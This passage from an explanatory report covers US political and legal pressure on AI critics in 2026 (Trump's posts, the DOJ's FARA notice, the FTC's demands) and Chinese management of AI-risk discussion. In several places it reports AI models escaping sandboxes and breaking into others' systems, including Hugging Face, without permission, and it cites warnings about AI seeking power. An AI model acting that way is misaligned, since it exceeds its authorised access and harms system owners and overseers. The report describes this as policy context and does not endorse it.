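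Legislators have good reason to ask about covert foreign influence, and a request for a briefing penalises nobody. Cotton's letter could have heavier consequences, because he asked prosecutors to investigate groups partly for what they had published.

### The president's posts

Trump began posting about AI on September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has long argued that limits on AI could let China overtake the United States.

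He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense. But if he is right about what the rules would do to them, their call for regulation is also a reason to think that Amodei and Sam Altman were sincere.

Trump's reply to an opinion was counter-speech, but his other posts that day came closer to a threat. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. According to Klippenstein, he added, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" In another post he called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

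China would be happy if the US rejected data centres, but this is poor evidence that it is responsible for the opposition. Texas might be happy if Utah rejected a data centre, and that wouldn't show that Texans had organised the protests. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the more modest argument that banning data centres would help China win the AI race, which could be true even if every opponent were acting independently.

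The word "BEWARE" matters because Trump can direct federal prosecutors. He did not identify the traitors or say what would happen to them. The Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, so opposing a data centre could not count as treason. An investigation can still seriously harm people even if it doesn't lead to a conviction. It is also unclear which "leakers" he meant, though an AI company employee with an unpublished test result might well have wondered whether the warning applied to them.

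On September 19 Trump wrote that his administration would be "looking for BAD", using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". In *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, Hampton (2026) treats this as part of the campaign against sceptics. But Trump may have meant misconduct by AI companies, since earlier that week he had boasted that his administration stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

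### What the Justice Department wrote

The department published its notice on September 16, reminding "both citizens and noncitizens" that anyone who acts "as an agent of any foreign power to carry out any public activity" must register with the government. As an example, it cited public demonstrations "designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power". Violators could face civil and criminal penalties, including up to five years in prison.

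The notice does not name anyone or mention AI, data centres or a particular protest, as Hampton acknowledges. The department also wrote that it "recognizes and protects the First Amendment rights" of people who express their opinions publicly.

The department was describing people who publicly further a foreign power's goals *as its agents*. Klippenstein's summary omits that essential condition and says that anyone furthering such goals in public must notify the government or risk arrest. On his version, an American who opposes a data centre could be a criminal merely because China would also like it cancelled, whereas the department's version would require the involvement of somebody acting for China.

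Activists opposed to the war on Iran thought the notice was about them. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) reprints a statement from The People's Forum, a left-wing organisation in New York. The statement calls the notice a pretext for prosecuting people who oppose the war or the blockade of Cuba. It does not mention AI and leaves out the notice's condition about agents. A few weeks earlier, House Republicans had subpoenaed The People's Forum and two other groups for internal communications and financial records.

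Both interpretations rely mainly on timing. The notice came two days after Trump's posts and about three months after Cotton's request for FARA charges. But it also followed the House subpoenas, and it gives public demonstrations as an example, which fits an antiwar movement at least as well as it fits that month's warnings about AI, which mostly came in posts and essays. Both interpretations could be partly right, because The People's Forum has acknowledged Singham as a donor, and a department interested in his network would have been looking at antiwar groups and data centre opponents at the same time.

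No known internal message shows whom the department had in mind. The claim that it was targeting AI critics is therefore a plausible guess, though Klippenstein's headline presents it as fact.

The notice could still frighten people who had nothing to do with China. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), an alert by the Washington law firm Wiley, quotes a passage about enemies "both foreign and domestic" and agents who "suborn sedition", which is dramatic language for a law about filing disclosures. It was also odd to address the general public, since professional lobbyists already have lawyers to tell them about FARA and such a warning mostly reaches people with no reason to register. Aaron and Hickey (2026) discussed the announcement as "unusual" in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a podcast for national security lawyers.

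### What FARA requires

Congress passed FARA in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, much of it from Nazi Germany. The law requires people who speak for a foreign government to disclose that they are doing so, but does not forbid them to speak. The Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the purpose is to let the public know the source of information meant to influence it. That is also the reason for wanting influencers to reveal who pays for their videos about AI.

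Going by Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, a law firm's summary, someone has to register only if all of these are true:

1. There is a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company, nonprofit or individual abroad.
2. The person acts at its order, request, direction or control, or at that of an intermediary whom the principal largely finances or directs.
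3. The person does political, publicity or similar work in the United States in the principal's interests.
4. No exemption applies.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful. The second condition protects people who merely agree with a foreign government. In a case about *The Irish People*, a newspaper that supported Irish republicans, a court found that shared staff, shared premises and similar views were not enough to make someone an agent. Prosecutors look for contracts, payments, reporting lines and emails that show one party working for the other.

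In 1941 prosecutors charged Laura Ingalls, a famous aviator who was urging Americans to stay out of the Second World War. Millions of Americans agreed with her, but the German Embassy was paying her a salary to say it, and a jury convicted her.

Ten years later, prosecutors charged the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. They relied heavily on the similarity between the Center's message and that of a peace organisation in Paris. The judge acquitted all the defendants because the prosecutors had not shown that the Center was working for the Paris organisation. But the Center had already closed after the Justice Department demanded that it register as a foreign agent, so the campaign against nuclear weapons lost an organisation despite the acquittal. The State Department went on to deny Du Bois a passport for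 years.

A second law, section 951, applies only to agents of foreign governments and officials. Cases under it usually involve espionage or other secret work, and violations carry up to ten years in prison. The law requires agents to give notice, and registering under FARA counts as that notice. The department cited both laws on September 16.

### An agent, a grant recipient and a protester

Three invented cases show how FARA would apply to people who campaign about AI.

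| Person | What they do | Must they register? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid agent | A consultant in Ohio accepts $50,000 from a Chinese ministry to organise a rally against a data centre | Yes | Doing it without any request from the ministry or its intermediaries |
| Grant recipient | An American group that lobbies for AI safety laws gets a tenth of its budget from a foundation in London and decides for itself how to spend it | Probably not | The foundation asks for a particular campaign |
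| Local protester | A farmer in Utah who worries about his water supply joins a rally and shares a video from Chinese state television | No | Someone acting for China recruits him to help |

Whether the consultant sincerely dislikes data centres doesn't matter, because she is doing the work at the ministry's request. She could still hold the rally if she registered and filed her disclosures. The ministry might then lose interest, because its funding would be public.

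The grant recipient has the hardest case. FARA covers private foreign donors as well as governments, though the department's warning about a "foreign power" does not make this clear. A foundation in London counts as a foreign principal just as a Chinese ministry does. The foundation's money alone does not make the group an agent, but a grant agreement that lists the bills the group must oppose might. The group could then avoid FARA by registering under the ordinary lobbying law, unless a foreign government was the main beneficiary.

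The rules for such groups may soon become stricter. The Biden administration had proposed clarifying that FARA's exemption for commercial work also covers nonprofits, but Meredith McCoy, a lawyer quoted in Venable's *Meredith McCoy Discusses FARA Enforcement and Nonprofit Implications with Politico* (2026), said she would not be surprised if a new rule gave them less leeway.

Under this definition, a foreign principal can be an American citizen who lives abroad, unless his permanent home is still in the United States. If Singham's permanent home is in Shanghai, a nonprofit that does political work at his request might have to register even if the Chinese government has never given him money. A FARA case would then not depend on Cotton's claim about the "ultimate paymaster", though the claim would still matter under section 951.

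Read literally, FARA covers people who act at the request of an intermediary working for a foreign principal. That could include the farmer, who otherwise looks safe, if the Ohio consultant had organised his rally and asked him to hold a sign. He would have a good defence, because he was not acting in China's interests and could not wilfully break a law when he had no idea who was paying for the rally. A prosecutor would probably never charge him, but he might still stay at home if he had read that demonstrators can get five years in prison.

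*Foreign Agents Registration Act*, by ICNL, a nonprofit that studies laws on civil society, accepts the need to protect American politics from foreign interference but calls the Act "overly broad and vague". *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that helps clients comply with the Act, also describes it as "loosely worded" and warns that prosecutors have plenty of room to bring novel test cases.

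### How strong is the evidence of Chinese influence?

Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality who plans a $100 billion data centre in Utah, made the best-known claim that China was paying protesters. He was referring to people who opposed his project. O'Leary later conceded he had "no evidence", and two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation, according to Hampton.

Hampton concludes that the claim has "collapsed". O'Leary's claim has, but his concession does not refute Cotton's, which rests on Singham's money and what his groups published. The evidence for Cotton's claim gets weaker at each step:

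1. Singham funds American groups, and some of them have acknowledged it.
2. Cotton says these groups have spent years producing content against American AI infrastructure.
3. Cotton says the Chinese government is ultimately paying, which Singham's denial contradicts.
4. The content would have to explain a good part of the opposition to data centres.

The last step is the least plausible. Hampton cites a 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, including 63% of Republicans. Marxist nonprofits influence few Republicans, and neighbours of data centres have their own reasons to object, such as electricity prices, water and noise.

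Suppose content funded from China had reached 20 million American adults and turned one in 20 of them against data centres. That would be a million people, or about 0.4% of adults. Without that content, opposition would still have been about 71%.

National polls can't rule out local influence, though. A county council may decide on a data centre after a hearing with 60 people in the room, and a paid organiser who brought 30 of them could matter a great deal. Foreign governments also tend to exploit existing disputes. During the 2016 election, Russians posing as Americans on Facebook organised real rallies on opposing sides of several issues. China could be doing something similar with data centres. Even if it is, that would not make the other people at a hearing foreign agents, and the right response would be to expose the organisers.

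Even less of the evidence concerns catastrophic risk. The June letters were about where companies build data centres. Trump merged that subject with fear of extinction. But the best-known September warnings came from employees of American AI companies, most of whom want their employers to succeed. Neither letter gives a reason to suspect these employees of working for China.

### Investigations and charges

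Adam Hickey, then a senior Justice Department official, counted only seven criminal prosecutions under FARA between 1966 and 2016. Cases became more common after the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, but in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

That September, Trump changed direction with a memorandum that told agencies to investigate nongovernmental organisations with close foreign ties for FARA violations, according to Caplin & Drysdale. In May 2026, a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman. Prosecutors alleged that he had received millions of dollars to lobby secretly for Venezuelan interests, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. His alleged conduct was much closer to that of the consultant in Ohio than to that of the farmer in Utah.

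*China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported on June 29 that a grand jury was investigating a former technology executive who funds left-wing activism across the United States. The description fits Singham. The report relied on one unnamed source, and a grand jury investigation is not a charge. The report came 11 weeks before the notice, so neither Trump's posts nor the notice can have caused the investigation. Since Singham's groups campaign on many subjects, the investigation might be unrelated to data centres.

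The department did bring foreign-agent charges that autumn. On November 18 it announced the indictment of a Russian accused of stalking and of surveilling a technology and defence company, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). On December 1 it announced that a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport, was charged with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents, according to its *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). These cases show that the department was enforcing foreign-agent laws, but they are not evidence that it was pursuing AI's critics.

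A case against activists would be difficult but not impossible. Jason Torchinsky, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, told Fox News that the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) was powerful but "a difficult tool to use". He thought sanctions law was easier to use in some cases because the government does not have to prove intent.

However, activists have lost a similar case. On August 5, an appeals court upheld the convictions of four Black nationalist and socialist activists for conspiring to act as agents of Russia, according to The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026). The jury had acquitted them of acting as agents, and they received probation. The Militant, a socialist weekly, calls it a FARA case, but the charges came under section 951 and the general conspiracy law. Caplin & Drysdale warn that people often confuse section 951 with FARA. Prosecutors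 had shown that the activists dealt with a particular Russian, who they said worked with his country's intelligence service. The precedent therefore poses little risk to AI critics who have no such dealings.

The greater risk for critics is an investigation that finds no violation. A FARA inquiry could burden a small nonprofit much as OpenAI's subpoenas did, and donors might leave before investigators cleared it. There is no public evidence that the notice made an AI critic withdraw a warning or cancel a protest. The People's Forum, which had more reason to worry than most, said it would not be intimidated.

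### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's posts had no obvious effect on public opinion. In the Associated Press and NORC poll taken about ten days later, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast.

Trump's own position soon began to change. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a co-chair. The force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models immediately and fix it, according to Stanciuc. This instruction is hard to square with calling the danger a hoax, though Trump could reply that models hacking companies is a real problem, unlike the idea that they will destroy humanity.

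By November, Trump had become willing to acknowledge AI risks and discuss limits, but not to accept strict rules. Early that month, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He also met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

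Trump's positions in September and November are consistent if he thinks that rules for American companies help China only when Chinese companies are exempt. But in September Altman, one of the executives Trump was arguing with, had said that AI companies needed the government's help with "international coordination", which is roughly what Trump later discussed with Xi.

The reasons for the shift are unclear, but they may include the midterm elections on November 3, AI's unpopularity with voters in both parties, and the extra time officials had had to study the summer's sandbox escapes. The shift makes it harder for the administration to argue that anyone who asks for guardrails is a traitor.

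### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before it decides whether to sue. Stanciuc reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. It was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

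There is a straightforward case for treating this as oversight. Both companies had admitted their models got into other people's computer systems without permission. If a company advertises strong safeguards and its own records show that they often fail, customers may have been misled. Ferguson has said companies should not release AI systems that aren't safe. An agency that can compel documents doesn't have to rely on the companies' own claims about safety. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

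One reason to see the demands as pressure is who received them. Amodei and Altman had just annoyed the president by calling for a slower pace, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so no Democrat was left there to object. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked a demand by Ferguson's FTC for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

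The choice of targets has an innocent explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that had announced the sandbox escapes, so an agency investigating those incidents would have had little choice but to start with them. The breadth of the demands is weak evidence either way, since agencies, like private lawyers, often ask for too much and then negotiate.

Even if the investigation is legitimate, it could discourage candour, as the Pentagon's sanction might. The FTC learned of the escapes partly because the companies disclosed them, and the next company to have one may wait longer to report it. US aviation regulators face the same problem and address it partly by promising pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes. The Super Intelligence Force's order to report rogue behaviour would probably work better with a similar promise.

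The planned demands to outside organisations could matter more for public debate. An evaluator that tested a model may hold evidence the FTC needs, but such groups also talk to worried employees, journalists and legislators, and many have warned about catastrophic risk. A request limited to test results would be hard to object to. If the FTC instead uses government power to demand everything a group has said to the press about AI danger, it will be repeating the broadest of OpenAI's requests to its critics.

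## How China's authorities manage discussion of AI risk

American officials accuse China of stirring up opposition to AI in the United States, but China's government also warns that AI could escape human control. Chinese scientists who talk publicly about human extinction hold prominent posts. It is unclear whether people without official standing could campaign on the subject, because the state can stop a campaign before most people hear of it.

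### Licences, deletions and signals

A Chinese newspaper or journal needs a state licence and an officially recognised sponsor. National regulations forbid it to publish anything that disturbs public order or undermines social stability. The same regulations cover academic work on AI. The publisher of *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* (Han, Zhou and Xu, 2025), a paper on global AI governance, states in an attached notice that articles it releases online must comply with them.

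Social media companies must remove banned content or risk fines and closure, so they have reason to delete more than the rules require. Writers also have to guess what is banned. Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes the leadership's red lines on public discussion as "ever-shifting". This uncertainty can discourage writers from discussing even permitted subjects.

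People in China who warn of a danger take an extra risk, because knowingly spreading false reports of disasters or epidemics is a crime that can bring up to seven years in prison. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction fits that offence poorly, but police can frighten people without a conviction. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making "untrue" statements after he told colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

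Campaigning is harder still, because many kinds of organisation need an official sponsor before they can register, and demonstrators need police permission. These rules apply whatever the subject, so a Chinese version of PauseAI would need approvals that PauseAI does not need in most democracies.

Editors and officials look to authoritative publications for hints about what they are allowed to say. One of the most important is *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal. An editor can point to a *Qiushi* article to defend publishing something similar if a superior objects, though the article isn't law.

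### Warnings from scientists and officials

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements about AI risk. The table combines some of its examples with two other documents.

| Date | Speaker | Warning | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI could cause human extinction, in the short term as well as the long term | UN Security Council |
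| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | People must be able to "press the stop button" | UN Security Council |
| May 2024 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Yaqin and foreign colleagues | AI brings extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of human control | The journal *Science* |
| September 2024 | National cybersecurity standards committee | AI might seek power and try to take control from humans | Guidance for Chinese developers |
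| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | Reckless competition between countries is a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore | World Economic Forum, Davos |
| July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Countries must "forestall loss of control" | World AI Conference, Shanghai |

MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. Most of the speakers in the table were also addressing foreigners, who may think better of China if its officials sound responsible. But Chinese readers can find some of the same warnings. Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management published a full Chinese translation of the *Science* paper a week after it appeared (*我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章*, 2024).

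The government has also addressed loss of control in its domestic guidance. The standards committee named the risk in its 2024 safety framework, and the 2025 edition covered how to prevent AI from "breaking loose", according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that a new framework includes a warning about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks when warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China in September 2026.

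According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report that people could lose control of human-level AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, reads these documents in Chinese, but it depends on the authorities' goodwill and so may be slow to criticise them.

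Scientists have been able to warn about AI risk more strongly than officials without obvious harm to their careers. Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, and two years later he was among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Yao and Xue. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation "a pivotal moment" for China's governance of frontier AI. In April 2026, Zeng told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

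### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* itself published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in which Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster), AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

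According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. On that looser reading, the essay predicts rapid progress but not necessarily runaway self-improvement, though it still describes a threat to human survival.

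The warning is also only one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan spends much more space on poor countries' lack of AI and on unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan wants AI kept under human control but also wants industry to have room to experiment, and doesn't propose slowing AI development. The essay recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would delay cooperation on the gravest danger.

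Sheehan's point about the outlet matters because similar statements had already appeared in less authoritative ones. In July, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He or she also explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk. Zhong quoted Yann LeCun's dismissal of such fears, but concluded that more and more people consider the risk real.

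Zhong partly blamed American policy, saying it leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. The Chinese state can easily permit such a warning because the models that escaped were American. State media's treatment of a Chinese company whose model escaped would be better evidence of how freely people can discuss the danger.

Officials have been much less welcoming to calls for a slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". This was counter-speech against Amodei, who runs an American company, but a Chinese editor might take it as a signal to avoid discussing a slowdown.

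### What chatbots may not say

Much of the best evidence of Chinese censorship in AI concerns chatbot output rather than public discussion of AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards under which developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The tests cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. A company can't legally launch a model in China without filing it with the internet regulator and meeting its standards.

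The project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. The third recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

These results show that developers build political limits into their products. They don't show that AI danger is a forbidden subject, since a model that won't answer questions about Taiwan's democracy might still answer questions about human extinction at length. None of the sensitive topics the China Media Project describes is about catastrophic AI risk, although a censor could stretch "undermining social stability" to cover almost any alarming claim.

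Catastrophic risk and censorship are easy to confuse in Chinese discussions of AI because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. In December 2024, major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw it as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on safeguards. The China Media Project countered that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to China's censorship standards. Both may be right, because a company can test whether a model helps with biological weapons and also test what it says about Taiwan. A Chinese official who promises "AI safety" is therefore not necessarily promising to address catastrophic risk.

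### Signs of censorship and of open discussion

There is little direct evidence that Chinese authorities have censored warnings about AI danger. One revealing case of self-censorship concerned communism rather than AI danger. On September 13, 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote a personal blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu thought AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few technology companies control most resources. He cut short his description of communism, writing, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

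Liu then described the second future without any such worry, and admitted that he was taking part in a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the technology anyway. He wrote about unemployment and concentrated power, not extinction, and directed much of his distrust at Anthropic and OpenAI. The post therefore doesn't show what would happen to someone who said that DeepSeek might kill everyone.

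Chinese academics also disagree in print about the risks of AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su and Jia object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, partly because the comparison leads people to think in Cold War terms and overlook countries other than the United States and China. In *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025), Chen contrasts people who want to accelerate AI with those who put controlling superintelligence first, and rejects both utopian and doomsday stories. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, including some on whether models seek power.

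Official warnings about AI can reach a large audience. In early 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to the risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users call it a lobster. The guide dealt with everyday hazards such as misinformation. Posts about the guide, called the "safe lobster farming manual," passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

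Some outreach is independent of the state. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) mentions several recent projects that explain AI safety to Chinese readers, including an account on Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site. But translating essays is very different from organising a campaign, and the authorities may not have noticed these projects or may not mind them while they are small.

### Two explanations

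One explanation for the lack of a prominent Chinese movement against dangerous AI is that the state lets approved experts give warnings but prevents independent campaigns. It has done this with other subjects it officially takes seriously. In February 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution. The environment minister praised the film, which drew well over 100 million views, but it disappeared from Chinese video sites within about a week.

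Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites and later checked which had disappeared. They reported in 2013 that censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. Censorship has tightened since then, so censors may now tolerate less criticism.

The other explanation is that fewer people in China want such a campaign. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many Chinese people. They may also trust the government to switch off a dangerous system. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. A movement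 that seemed foreign would probably struggle to win over both the public and officials.

These explanations are compatible, and the first could partly cause the second, because people who rarely hear anyone question the pace of AI are less likely to question it themselves. If nobody tries to organise, the censors have nothing to delete, so an absence of deletions would not show that they would allow a campaign.

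Several kinds of evidence could help tell them apart.

| Evidence | If the state blocks campaigns | If few people want one |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers save at once and check a week later | Warnings survive, but calls to organise disappear | Both survive, but few people call for action |
| Leaked instructions to editors and platforms | They restrict petitions or calls for a slowdown | They do not mention the subject |
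| Attempts to register an independent group | Officials refuse or find reasons to delay | Hardly anyone applies |
| Confidential interviews with AI company staff and editors | They describe warnings they dared not publish | They describe little interest |

The first test requires comparing deletion rates. Suppose censors delete 40 of every 100 posts that warn about a new AI model and ask people to sign a petition against it, but only 2 of every 100 that give the warning alone. That would suggest that they care more about organising than about the warning. If they also delete 40 of every 100 posts promoting petitions about school meals, they are not singling out AI risk. The state would still be preventing a campaign about AI risk, but under the same rules as other campaigns.
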